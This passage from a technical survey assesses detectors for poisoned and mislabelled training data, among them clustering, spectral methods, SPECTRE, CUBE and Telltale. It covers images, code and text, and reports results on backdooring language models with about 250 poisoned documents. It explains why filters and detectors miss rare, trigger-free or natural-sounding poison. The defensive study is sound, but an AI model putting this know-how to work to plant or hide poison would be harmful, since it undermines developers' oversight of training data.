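Reclassification separates the two groups widely, but it requires another training run for each suspect cluster. Relative size barely separates them. The class at 29% was a set of warning signs with 30% poison, and it split much like the most lopsided clean classes. Its silhouette score was 0.09 with and without poison, so no cutoff on that score could have detected the poison.

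When the clusters did separate poisoned images from clean ones, they did so almost perfectly. With 10% of each MNIST class poisoned, clustering the network's activations correctly labeled 99.97% of the digits as clean or poisoned. Clustering raw pixels got only 58.6% right, which is worse than calling every digit clean (90%). On traffic signs with 15% or 33% poison, clustering activations was 100% accurate. Accuracy was still 99.9% when 7s, 8s and 9s shared one label and the poison came from 4s, 5s and 6s. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the network having to learn the difference between a 4 and a 7, but not between a 7 and an 8 with the same label.

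They also suggest showing a reviewer the average of each cluster's images, or a mosaic of small copies of them. For the poisoned images labelled as speed limits, the mosaic showed stop signs with sticky notes on them. Once the true class is known, the images can be relabelled instead of deleted. In an MNIST test, further training on the relabelled images removed the backdoor in 14 passes, compared with 80 for training from scratch.

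All of these image tests had at least 10% poison in the target class and used triggers that were easy to see. Later tests were less favourable. A survey, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), notes that representations do not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), silhouette scores for sets with and without triggered images overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than backdoored ones. However, those backdoors were patterns that happen to fool normally trained networks, so training on poisoned data had not separated the triggered images from the others.

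### SPECTRE

Hayase and colleagues designed SPECTRE to detect small groups of poisoned images that the top principal component misses. SPECTRE reduces the target class to *k* dimensions, whitens it with the robust covariance estimate, and scores the images. Like the PCA filter, it then removes 1.5 times as many images as are expected to be poisoned.

The score is a compromise between two simpler ones. Let $\tilde h_i$ be a whitened representation, $\tilde\Sigma$ the covariance of all of them, and $\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2$ its largest eigenvalue. Then

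$$\tau_i=\frac{\tilde h_i^\top Q\,\tilde h_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)},\qquad Q=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2-1}\right).$$

With α = 0, this score is the squared length of the vector divided by *k*, so every direction counts equally. As α grows, the score approaches the squared projection on the top direction. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, which gives the top direction about 55 times the weight of a direction with variance 1. This intermediate value helps when the poisoned images carry different triggers and so move in different directions. With 250 poisoned images split between two triggers, squared length missed 69, the top direction missed 97, and α = 4 missed 30.

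SPECTRE and the PCA filter were tested on CIFAR-10, using poisoned images of trucks labelled "deer" with a one-pixel trigger. The PCA filter failed when there were between about 64 and 256 poisoned images, while SPECTRE removed the backdoor throughout that range. The table gives the share of triggered test images on which the backdoor worked.

| Poisoned images | No defence | PCA filter | Clustering | SPECTRE |
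|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the PCA filter made the backdoor stronger because it deleted mostly clean images, which raised the poisoned share of the class. The result for 250 is much worse than Tran and colleagues' results with as many poisoned images and the same type of network, possibly because the trigger and the pair of classes were different.

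The clustering column is an imperfect test of Chen and colleagues' method. Hayase and colleagues used knowledge of the poison to choose the right cluster, but then removed a random selection of images from it. If the cluster also contained many clean images, most of the poisoned ones would have stayed in the training data.

Without whitening, SPECTRE's other steps found none of the 125 poisoned images. Adding whitening with the ordinary covariance raised this to 51, and using the robust covariance instead raised it to 124. SPECTRE also did well on clean-label poison, where the PCA filter's results depended heavily on the number of poisoned images. In one such attack, the filter found all 250 poisoned images but only 1 when there were 125, while SPECTRE found all of them in both cases.

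### What the auditor has to know or guess

Both the PCA filter and SPECTRE need an estimate of the poisoning rate, because it determines how many images they remove. Suppose an auditor expects at most 250 poisoned images in a class and there are actually 500. The filter removes 375, so at least 125 poisoned images remain, and 125 were enough for an attack success rate of 62.7% in the table above. If the estimate is too high, the auditor loses clean images instead.

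Published poisoning rates are also easy to misread because papers define them differently. For Hayase and colleagues, "10%" means 500 poisoned images for the 5,000 clean ones in the target class. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* uses the share of the whole training set, so 10% means 5,000 poisoned images, all with the target label, and half of the target class is poisoned. This probably explains why the spectral scores were close to chance in that test. When the two groups are equally large, their means are equally far from the class mean, so a squared projection can't separate them.

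| Poison in training set | Poison in target class | Recall of clustering | Spectral AUROC | Best possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 91.6% | 0.934 | 0.96 |
| 5% | 33% | 96.0% | 0.811 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 50% | 0% | 0.545 | 0.78 |

The last column is calculated from the set-up. This study's spectral score is an image's percentile within its own class. Every clean class therefore has a top 10% too, and even a perfect ranking of the target class would not reach 1. Most of the decline between the first two rows comes from this scoring method. The clustering failed because it ignored any cluster with more than 35% of its class, a rule meant to prevent false alarms. At the highest rate, it flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of five runs.

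The defender may also not know which class the attacker targeted. The PCA filter works without this information because it removes images from every class, and activation clustering checks each class separately. SPECTRE tries to identify the target. For each class, it removes the images it flags, whitens the whole class with the covariance of the remaining images, and computes the average score. If the flagged images were poisoned, the remaining images are nearly clean, and the poison stands out strongly against them. It then selects the class with the highest average as the target. This selection was correct in every test in which the backdoor worked more than a third of the time.

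SPECTRE chooses the number of dimensions, *k*, in the same way because no fixed value worked in every test. In one clean-label attack with 500 poisoned images, *k* had to be 55 or less, and the method failed completely at 60. With 31 poisoned images divided between two triggers, *k* had to be at least 85. Across Hayase and colleagues' tests, *k* = 20 found 76.5% of the poison on average and *k* = 100 found 86.8%, but their worst cases were 0% and 4%. The automatic choice averaged 98.2%, with a worst case of 87.1%.

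An auditor also usually can't assume that the data contains poison. SPECTRE always selects a target class, and both it and the PCA filter remove their quota of images even from clean data. Activation clustering can mark a class as clean, but not reliably. In five runs on clean CIFAR-10 in the *Fusing* study, it flagged no images in three runs and 1,731 and 1,499 images in the other two, for unknown reasons.

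### Following each image through training

Telltale, the method in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, NDSS 2025), avoids several of these guesses by representing each training example as a series of losses. The loss measures how wrong the network's output is, and Telltale records it for every example after each pass through the data. The series contains no information about image content or layers, so the method also works on audio and text, and on networks that predict a number instead of a class.

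The raw series of clean and poisoned examples overlap, so Telltale processes them first:

1. It discards the part before the network stops improving on validation data, because the differences are clearer afterwards.
2. A small recurrent network, trained to compress and rebuild the series, reduces each one to fewer numbers.
3. A Fourier transform converts the result into frequencies, each with an amplitude and a phase.
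4. DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, groups points that have enough neighbours within a fixed radius and treats the rest as outliers. It doesn't need to know the number of clusters, so it can put a clean dataset into a single one.

On CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training set poisoned, Telltale found 99.9% of BadNets images and wrongly flagged 0.17% of the clean ones, for a precision of about 86%. Against Narcissus, a clean-label attack that needs only 25 images in 50,000, it found 96% and wrongly flagged 0.61%. Precision fell to about 7%, with roughly 300 clean images flagged alongside 24 poisoned ones, mostly because so few images were poisoned. That is still a short list for a reviewer. The lowest detection rate in the main tests was 94.65%, on recordings of spoken digits.

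On clean CIFAR-10, Telltale flagged 1.24% of the images, or about 620. CT and ASSET, two detectors from 2023 that need some trusted clean data, flagged 6.6% and 37%. Much of Telltale's advantage comes from DBSCAN. When Telltale used 2-means instead, it flagged 51% of the clean images. In two of the attacks, the network misclassified about 59% of the clean images that Telltale flagged, so these may have been unusual or mislabelled. The trained network also did not give the attacker's label to most of the poisoned images that Telltale missed.

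Gao and colleagues measured how much most of the steps contribute. Without the recurrent network, the detection rate fell to 85% and the false alarm rate rose to 35%. Without the Fourier transform, the rates were 83% and 40%. The only evidence for using both amplitude and phase is a set of t-SNE maps, in which the poisoned images separate best when the data include both. Gao and colleagues report no detection rates for amplitude or phase alone.

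### Pretrained encoders and the 2026 image studies

An auditor who uses a pretrained encoder does not have to train a model on the suspect data. However, the encoder may not produce the structure that these detectors look for, and DINOv2 did not in Dey and Islam's test.

De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, address clean-label attacks that have no trigger and aim to make the trained network misclassify one particular image. For each training image, they record the mean and variance of a pretrained network's features at many depths, and they compute the same statistics for each class. They treat an image as suspect if it is closer to another class than to its own. This doesn't require the poisoned images to be outliers. They argue that outlier tests on the last layer, including spectral signatures, work only when the attacker poisons few images, because such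 tests look for departures from the majority.

In *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) train ordinary classifiers to tell normal images from altered ones using the output of ImageBind, an encoder with 1.2 billion parameters. A support vector machine trained on 100 images from a set of 1,000 classified all the others correctly. It was also the best of four classifiers on two collections of faces it had not trained on, although all four did less well on images altered by a subtler method called C&W.

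These results provide little evidence about backdoors. The "poisoned" images had no trigger. Gupta and Passerone altered their pixels to fool an existing classifier, and did not train a model on them to see whether its behaviour changed. The classifiers used to detect the alteration also learned from labelled examples of it, which an auditor facing an unknown attack doesn't have. The only evidence that normal and altered images separate without labels is again a few t-SNE maps. Gupta and Passerone report a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 3.12 for the largest one, but in t-SNE this number measures how badly the map reproduces the neighbourhoods in the data, not how far apart the normal and altered images are.

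*PIFC-CLD* (Abomakhleb, Abd Jalil and colleagues, 2026) also uses 2-means clustering, but starts from a misclassified image that someone has already noticed. The method finds that image's nearest neighbours among the training images of the wrongly predicted class and splits them into two clusters. The cluster nearer to the misclassified image should be the poisoned one, because the attack works by moving poisoned images towards their target. With 25 neighbours on CIFAR-10, the paper reports 99% precision and 95% recall.

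The recall figure probably covers only the poisoned images among the neighbours, because according to the set-up, 10% or 20% of the training data was poisoned, and 25 neighbours can't include 95% of thousands of images. The description of the method also contradicts itself. The method selects the nearer cluster in the text and one equation, but the farther one in the printed algorithm. Even if the numbers are correct, the method is for investigating a known failure, so an auditor who has not yet seen one has no image to start from.

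## Text and code data for language models

The image detectors above search one class at a time, which accounts for much of their success. In CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images are 5% of a class of 5,000 but only 0.5% of the whole dataset. Without class labels, an auditor would have to search all 50,000 images at once. Tran and colleagues' condition would then require a shift of about 35σ instead of 11σ, and σ would also be larger because it would include the differences between cats, trucks and ships.

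A pretraining corpus consists of unlabelled documents, and a fine-tuning set pairs instructions with free-form answers. Most of the variation in text representations comes from ordinary properties such as topic, style and length. Pretraining corpora can run to billions of documents, so a few hundred poisoned ones are a tiny share.

### Clustering labelled text

Some text datasets have classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, and the methods for images carry over best to these. *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) introduces a detector for such data called CUBE. CUBE trains a language model on the suspect data and its labels, then uses the model's last hidden state for each text as the representation. It reduces these representations to 10 dimensions with UMAP and groups them with HDBSCAN, a relative of the DBSCAN algorithm that Telltale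 uses. For each label, it keeps only the largest cluster.

Cui and colleagues tested CUBE on three datasets with 10% poisoning and four kinds of trigger. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on 70% to 100% of triggered test inputs. The table gives the attack success rate after CUBE, then the rate after a perfect filter that removes all the poison and nothing else.

| Trigger | Film reviews (SST-2) | Hate speech (HSOL) | News topics (AG's News) |
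|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 15.9% / 12.3% | 100% / 7.8% | 0.7% / 0.9% |
| Inserted sentence | 24.0% / 15.4% | 5.0% / 8.0% | 0.6% / 0.5% |
| Changed syntax | 45.6% / 32.5% | 10.5% / 7.7% | 5.7% / 5.0% |
| Changed style | 22.4% / 29.0% | 5.9% / 3.8% | 4.7% / 5.0% |

(The perfect filter doesn't reach zero because rewriting a sentence can mislead even a model without a backdoor.)

In 11 of the 12 tests, CUBE came fairly close to the perfect filter. It also worked against attacks that changed syntax or style, which tools that look for suspicious words mostly missed. In the remaining test, which inserted words into the hate-speech data, CUBE had no effect, while ONION, a tool that looks for out-of-place words, reduced attack success to 43%. Cui and colleagues don't explain why CUBE failed. On clean data, CUBE lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

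CUBE did much worse when less of the data was poisoned. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) reports that CUBE lowered the success rates of six attacks on the film reviews by only 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points when 0.3% of the sentences were poisoned. That is about 21 sentences out of 6,920, which may be too few for HDBSCAN to group into a cluster.

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, tested CUBE on a model that writes answers instead of choosing a class. Unlike many earlier defences, CUBE doesn't rely on the probabilities of a few classes, so it can be used on generative models, which output a probability for every word piece at every position. With 10% of a question-answering dataset poisoned and Llama-2-7B as the model, CUBE reduced the success rates of three attacks from at least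 95% to zero, but the share of clean questions that the model answered exactly as expected fell by 3.0 to 3.6 percentage points, from about 63%. The clean and poisoned examples had each split into two clusters, so keeping only the largest cluster probably discarded many clean examples.

Wu and colleagues' own method, GraCeFul, instead represents each training example by its gradient for the model's last weight matrix, which describes how training on that example would change those weights. It converts the gradient to frequencies, keeps the lowest 1/64 of them, and reduces these to 32 numbers with PCA. It then splits the examples into two clusters and discards the smaller one. GraCeFul doesn't require first fine-tuning the model on the suspect data, and Wu and colleagues report recall near 100% and an average attack success rate of 0%. But because it always discards a cluster, it would also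 delete part of a clean dataset.

### Spectral signatures on code

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested the PCA filter on models that summarize Python functions. Earlier researchers had adapted the filter to code by scoring examples along the top 10 principal components instead of one, which became the usual setting.

Le and colleagues used three kinds of trigger: a fixed change to the code, a change with random variation, and a change adapted to each function. None of these affected what the code does. They tested each trigger at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, for a total of nine attack scenarios. Without a defence, every attack succeeded on 100% of triggered test inputs. They tried 28 versions of the filter against each attack, varying the number of directions (seven values from 1 to 50), the network that supplied the representations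 (CodeBERT or CodeT5), and the share of data removed (10% or 15%). Each of the resulting 252 experiments required retraining a model on the filtered data.

The number of directions mattered most at the lowest poisoning rate, 1%, where the average attack success rate after filtering was 10.8% with ten or more directions and 97.8% with three or fewer. This fits the variance calculation for PCA, since the direction that separates a 1% group is likely to come after several directions of ordinary variation.

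This protection also meant discarding many clean examples. When only 1% of the examples are poisoned, a filter that removes 10% of the data discards at least nine clean examples for every poisoned one, and one that removes 15% discards at least 14.

At higher poisoning rates, the order reversed. At 5% poisoning, the averages were 75.9% with few directions and 82.2% with many. At 10%, they were 90.1% and 91.7%. These differences are smaller than their margins of error, so the reversal could be due to chance. A real reversal would be plausible, though, because a larger poisoned group should appear in the first few components, and additional directions would then mostly add noise to the score.

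The next table compares the usual setting with the best of the 28 in each scenario. The numbers are attack success rates after filtering.

| Trigger | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0% → 0% | 98% → 28% | 100% → 42% |
| Randomly varied | 0% → 0% | 100% → 4% | 100% → 99% |
| Adapted to each function | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 39% → 14% |

Le and colleagues count the usual setting as suboptimal in six of the nine scenarios and report an average improvement of 41.67 percentage points. In their results, however, the best setting gave lower attack success than the usual one in only five scenarios. The sixth seems to be the adapted trigger at 1%, where both settings reduced attack success to zero and only the quality of the summaries differed. Le and colleagues also chose the best setting after seeing the results, which a real auditor can't do.

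### Why high recall may not protect a model

Retraining a model for every setting is expensive, so researchers often compare filters by recall alone. In Le and colleagues' experiments, recall had only a weak rank correlation (0.31) with actual protection. A simple calculation suggests why. If a filter with recall *r* removes a fraction *m* of all the examples, the poisoned share of what remains is

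$$\varepsilon_{\text{left}}=\frac{\varepsilon(1-r)}{1-m}.$$

Suppose the filter removes 15% of the data and catches 90% of the poisoned samples. If 10% of the original data was poisoned, about 1.2% of the remaining data is poisoned, and 1% was enough for every attack in the study to succeed completely. If 1% of the original data was poisoned, the remaining data is about 0.12% poisoned.

Le and colleagues therefore recommend the negative predictive value, which is the share of the remaining examples that are clean, or 1 − ε_left. Its correlation with protection was 0.76. The formula implies that recall and the negative predictive value should rank filters in almost the same order at a fixed poisoning rate, so it is puzzling that their reported correlations with protection at 5% poisoning were −0.05 and 0.57, respectively. Neither measure can be calculated in a real audit, since both require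 knowing which examples are poisoned.

The auditor also needs a rough estimate of the poisoning rate to choose the number of directions. Le and colleagues suggest estimating it from test performance. If the test examples come from the same poisoned source as the training data, a model that has learned the attacker's summary gets the poisoned ones right, which inflates its score. At 10% poisoning, the summary score (BLEU) rose from 17.7 to about 26, while at 1% it changed by less than 2 points. An unexpectedly high score would therefore suggest that the poisoning rate is high and that the auditor should use a small number of directions.

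CodeBERT and CodeT5 are small models from 2020 and 2021, so Le and colleagues repeated part of the test on a newer one, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters. At 1% poisoning, increasing the number of directions from 10 to 50 reduced attack success from 25% to 12.5% for the adapted trigger and from 100% to 50% for the randomly varied one. The fixed trigger still worked every time. These percentages are all multiples of 12.5%, which suggests there were very few triggered test inputs. The drop from 25% to 12.5% could reflect a change in just one input.

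Ordinary properties of code, such as a function's length, seem to explain some of the filter's misses. With CodeBERT at 1% poisoning, the poisoned functions that the filter missed averaged 114 tokens (word pieces), while the ones it caught averaged 92. With CodeT5, the missed functions were shorter, averaging 74 tokens compared with 102 for the caught ones. Length may therefore affect a function's score, but the direction of the effect depends on the network.

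### Insecure code without a trigger

In all of these attacks, the poisoned examples share something added to their text or code. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) studies poison that has no trigger. Each poisoned example pairs an ordinary description of a programming task with code that does the task insecurely. A model trained on such data may write insecure code for similar requests.

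Poisoned examples that contain insecure code should be hard for a linear detector to find. The secure and insecure versions of a program do the same thing and often differ in only a few details, so their representations are probably close together. The flaws are also of many kinds, so the poisoned examples have no obvious common direction.

Improta poisoned 5% to 20% of a training set of about 1,200 examples and fine-tuned three models on it. The measure was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*,

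$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The best F1 for spectral signatures was 0.34, with the CodeT5+ model at 20% poisoning, where precision was 50% and recall was 25%. The best for activation clustering was 0.40, with the AST-T5 model. Both scores are weak, since flagging every example in a dataset with 20% poisoning gives an F1 of 0.33.

The representations from CodeBERT were even less useful. At 20% poisoning, only 3% of the examples the spectral method flagged were poisoned, while random selection would have given about 20%. The insecure examples were less extreme than the secure ones along the directions the method used.

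Improta tested activation clustering with two projections, PCA and t-SNE, and two clustering algorithms, *k*-means and agglomerative clustering, which repeatedly merges the two closest groups. No combination was consistently best. PCA with *k*-means did better on AST-T5 at the higher poisoning rates, while t-SNE with *k*-means sometimes did better on CodeT5+.

The choice of reduction and clustering methods had a large effect on false alarms. On clean data, t-SNE with *k*-means flagged 61% of the examples for CodeT5+, and PCA with *k*-means flagged 55% for AST-T5. Both figures are more than half of the data, so the method can't have been flagging the smaller of its two clusters. PCA with agglomerative clustering flagged only 1% for CodeT5+. Agglomerative clustering can split off a few unusual examples, so this low rate doesn't necessarily mean better detection.

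The best detector in the study was Semgrep, a static analyser that doesn't use representations. It checks source code against a list of known insecure patterns without running the code. It found about 60% of the poisoned examples at every poisoning rate, and its F1 rose from 0.40 at 5% poisoning to 0.70 at 20%. Because Semgrep looks for the flaw itself, it can find flawed code even when that code isn't unusual in the dataset.

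Most of the rise in F1 comes from the base rate. Semgrep flagged 91 of 1,200 examples in the clean dataset, or 7.6%. With the same recall and false alarm rate, its precision would be about 7% if 1% of the examples were poisoned. Improta recommends Semgrep as a first-stage check, but it can only find flaws that its rules describe, so it wouldn't catch a false claim in ordinary prose.

### About 250 documents, whatever the size of the corpus

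These studies tested detectors at poisoning rates between 0.3% and 20%, but backdoors in pretraining data can work at far lower rates. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In their main comparison, each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The poisoned documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

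The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well a given number of poisoned examples worked.

Anthropic, which took part in this study, describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

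Adding clean data makes poisoned documents harder for an auditor to find but leaves the backdoor working, because the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents, while the linear detection condition depends on their share of the data.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion for the largest. Tran and colleagues' condition requires a shift of $\sqrt{6/\varepsilon}\,\sigma$. If the clean and poisoned documents have the same average length, this is about 410σ for the smallest model and 1,930σ for the largest.

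Today's corpora are larger still. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. English Wikipedia has roughly 7 million articles, so Dolma 3 should have about 10 billion documents. None of these studies tested whether 250 poisoned documents would still be enough at that size. If they were, they would make up one in 40 million documents.

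| Corpus | Documents | Poisoned share | Shift that meets Tran and colleagues' condition | Shift at the finite-sample threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600-million-parameter model | 7 million | 0.0035% | 410σ | 26σ |
| 13-billion-parameter model | 155 million | 0.00016% | 1,930σ | 56σ |
| Dolma 3 | 10 billion | 0.0000025% | 15,500σ | 160σ |

The last column uses the threshold for Gaussian noise from the section on linear projection, with 4,096 numbers per document. It grows much more slowly than the condition because a larger corpus also gives a better estimate of the covariance.

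Shifts this large are mostly impossible. If the auditor scales every representation to length 1, as is common for text, and the mean is close to zero, the variances along the 4,096 perpendicular directions add up to about 1. The largest variance is then at least about 1/4,096, so σ is at least about 1/64. The mean of the poisoned documents is at most 1 away from zero, which limits the shift to about 64σ.

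Even a shift of 64σ is possible only if the representations vary equally in every direction, and representations of text don't. If a single direction, perhaps one that separates code from prose, accounts for 5% of the variance, σ along it is about 0.22 and the largest possible shift is 4.5σ. The first two thresholds in the last column therefore can't be reached in practice either.

Poisoned documents are so rare that even a better detector could flag mostly clean ones. In the corpus for the 13-billion-parameter model, a method with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag about 1.5 million documents to find 225 poisoned ones. Reviewers would have to read nearly 7,000 documents for each poisoned one they found.

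An auditor could get around this by searching smaller groups. If 5,000 documents could be isolated that included all 250 poisoned ones, the poisoning rate would again be 5% and the required shift 11σ. Documents could be grouped by website, collection date or similarity, but this would help only if the poisoned documents ended up together, because poison spread over many sites and topics would remain a tiny share of every group.

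### What corpus filters remove

Developers filter web text heavily before training. Graf and colleagues tested whether this filtering also removes poisoned text planted in the public comments on web pages. They placed the text in saved copies of pages, so no real site was affected, and ran the copies through the filters used for Dolma 3.

About 72% of the planted comments survived plain-text extraction. Of the pages that still contained one, 28.8% passed rules on features such as length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed a check for English, and 47.1% of those passed a quality classifier. In total, 5.5% of the pages that still contained a planted comment after extraction passed all three filters.

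The same filters let through 7.2% of pages with their original comments. They were removing pages with comments in general, at nearly the same rate whether or not the comments were poisoned. This reduces the poisoned and clean data together, so the poisoning rate hardly changes. Removing duplicate documents did not affect the planted comments.

Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed planted gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of planted claims, such as the claim that one car brand is better than another, kept their meaning. Natural-sounding claims are also harder to detect as outliers because the web contains many similar opinions.

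Graf and colleagues trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on data in which 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned, to test whether such claims affect a model. The largest model preferred the favoured brand in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. The difference shrank from 19 percentage points to 2.6 after instruction tuning on clean data. Smaller models kept more of the effect.

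Graf and colleagues suggest filtering a page's comments separately from its main text, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find added text. Both would give a projection-based audit smaller groups of text in which poisoned samples make up a larger share.

### Auditing the tuned model without its data

Instruction-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining corpora, so a given number of poisoned samples makes up a larger share of the data, which helps an auditor. But people who download a model often can't see its training data. For this situation, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) developed an audit in *Localize-and-Detect* that needs only the outputs of the tuned model and its base model.

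They looked for poisoning that makes a model insert a certain name, phrase or sentence whenever it does a certain task, such as writing a short verse. The task itself activates the behaviour, so there is no trigger phrase to find. Each poisoned model was trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones, so the poisoned examples made up 1.0% to 4.8% of the total.

The audit first gives the base and tuned models prompts from 141 tasks and selects the three tasks on which their next-token predictions differ most. It then samples responses for these tasks and looks for a word or phrase that occurs in none of the base model's responses but adds something new to at least 60% of the tuned model's.

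The audit identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Many of the attacks it missed were weak. It found 45 of the 53 attacks that put the planted content in at least 60% of responses. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether access to the models' representations would improve the audit. They averaged the final hidden states for each task and ranked the tasks by the cosine distance between the two models. The right task was among the top three for only 25 of the 108 models, compared with 73 when they used the predictions. When they compared against clean models tuned on the same tasks, the right task was among the top three for all 108, but an auditor will rarely have such models.

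A score based on hidden states was also barely better than chance at identifying which responses contained the planted content, with an AUROC of 0.519 on 9,720 responses from the poisoned models. This doesn't rule out that the hidden states contain the information in a form that this score doesn't capture.

The output-based audit depends on having the right task on its list. When Sun and colleagues removed that task, the audit classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. It also does poorly when the planted content varies, because no single phrase occurs often enough to be detected.

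When the method works, though, it can recover the planted text. The planted word or name was the same every time in 36 models, and for 21 of these, the method's first suggestion was exactly that text when it was given the right task. An auditor who does have the training data could then search it for that text and read the examples containing it.

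## Finding mislabelled examples

Poisoned samples that share a trigger can form their own group, but label errors usually don't. If an annotator accidentally labels a photograph of a cat "dog", the photograph still lies among ordinary cats in a representation that reflects content, so an outlier score computed over the whole dataset won't flag it. The label "dog" is also common, so the auditor can find the error only by comparing each example's position with its label.

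### Disagreement with the nearest neighbours

One way to do this is to look at the labels nearby. SimiFeat, a detector that Zhu, Dong and Liu (2021) introduced in *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict*, takes representations from an existing network and finds the ten nearest neighbours of each image. Let $\hat y$ be the vector that holds the share of neighbours with each label. The voting version of SimiFeat flags an image if the most common label in $\hat y$ differs from the image's own. The ranking version gives an image with label *j* the score

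$$\text{score}=\frac{\hat y^\top e_j}{\|\hat y\|}=\frac{\hat y_j}{\|\hat y\|},$$

where $e_j$ is the vector with a 1 for label *j* and zeros elsewhere. This is the cosine similarity between the neighbours' labels and the image's own label.

Suppose an image labelled "dog" has seven neighbours labelled "cat", two labelled "dog" and one labelled "deer". The vote is "cat", so the voting version flags the image. The length of $\hat y$ is $\sqrt{0.7^2+0.2^2+0.1^2}\approx0.73$, so the score is 0.2/0.73, or 0.27. With the label "cat", the same image would score 0.95.

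The score also depends on how the other neighbours' labels are split. If four neighbours are labelled "dog" and six "cat", the score for "dog" is 0.55. If four are labelled "dog", three "cat" and three "deer", it is 0.69, although the share of "dog" labels is the same.

The ranking version sorts all images with the same label by score and flags those with the lowest scores. It uses the representations and the recorded labels to estimate how many to flag, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the error rate. Both versions repeat the check 21 times on randomly altered copies of the images and keep the flags that appear in more than half of the rounds.

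Zhu and colleagues also calculated how reliable the vote is. For two classes in which each label is wrong with probability at most *e*, independently of the others, the chance of a correct vote is at least

$$(1-\delta_k)\;P\!\left(\mathrm{Bin}(k+1,\,1-e)>\tfrac{k+1}{2}\right).$$

Here $\delta_k$ is the probability that an image and its *k* neighbours don't all belong to the same true class, and Bin is the number of correct labels among the *k* + 1, including the image's own. With ten neighbours, the second factor is 98.8% when 20% of the labels are wrong and 75% when 40% are. Using more neighbours makes the vote more reliable but raises $\delta_k$, because some are more likely to come from other classes.

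The table shows how much the representation matters on CIFAR-10. The middle column is $1-\delta_{10}$, and the last is the F1 score of the ranking version on human-annotated labels, about 16% of which are wrong.

| Network that supplies the representations | All ten neighbours in the same true class | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on CIFAR-100 without labels | 19% | 60% |
| Trained on ImageNet | 48% | 80% |
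| CLIP, trained on web images and captions | 64% | 87% |
| Trained on CIFAR-10 without labels | 69% | 83% |
| Trained on correct CIFAR-10 labels | 99% | 98% |

Detection is better than you might expect from the middle column, because a vote is right as long as the largest group among the ten neighbours has the correct label. An auditor can't use the last network because it depends on correct labels, which the auditor is trying to recover.

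### Alignment with the direction of the class

The other approach asks how well an example fits the class it is labelled with. FINE, from Kim, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *FINE Samples for Learning with Noisy Labels*, does this with one direction per class. For the representations $z_i$ of all examples labelled *k*, it computes

$$G_k=\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} z_i z_i^\top,\qquad f_i=(u_{y_i}^\top z_i)^2,$$

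where $u_k$ is the eigenvector of $G_k$ with the largest eigenvalue. It then fits a mixture of two Gaussians to the scores in each class and treats the group with the lower mean as mislabelled.

FINE's score closely resembles Tran and colleagues' spectral score, except that low scores are the suspicious ones. Tran and colleagues first subtract the class mean, so their top direction is the one along which members of the class differ most. FINE doesn't subtract the mean, so its top direction points roughly towards a typical member of the class. A cat mislabelled as a dog aligns poorly with that direction, so it gets a low score.

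A simplified case shows when this works. Suppose the real dogs lie along a unit vector *v* and the cats labelled "dog" lie along a unit vector *w*, 60° from *v*. With 20% of the class mislabelled, *u* is about 7° from *v*, and the dogs score 0.99 and the cats 0.36. With 40% mislabelled, *u* is 20° from *v*, and the scores are 0.88 and 0.59. At 50%, *u* lies midway between *v* and *w*, and the scores are equal. If *v* and *w* are at right angles, the scores stay at 1 and 0 as long as the dogs are in the majority.

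Kim and colleagues prove a bound of this kind. With τ wrong labels for each correct one and an angle θ between *v* and *w*, and leaving out terms that vanish as the number of correct examples grows, it is

$$\|uu^\top-vv^\top\|_2\le\frac{3\tau\cos\theta}{1-\tau(\sin\theta+3\cos\theta)}.$$

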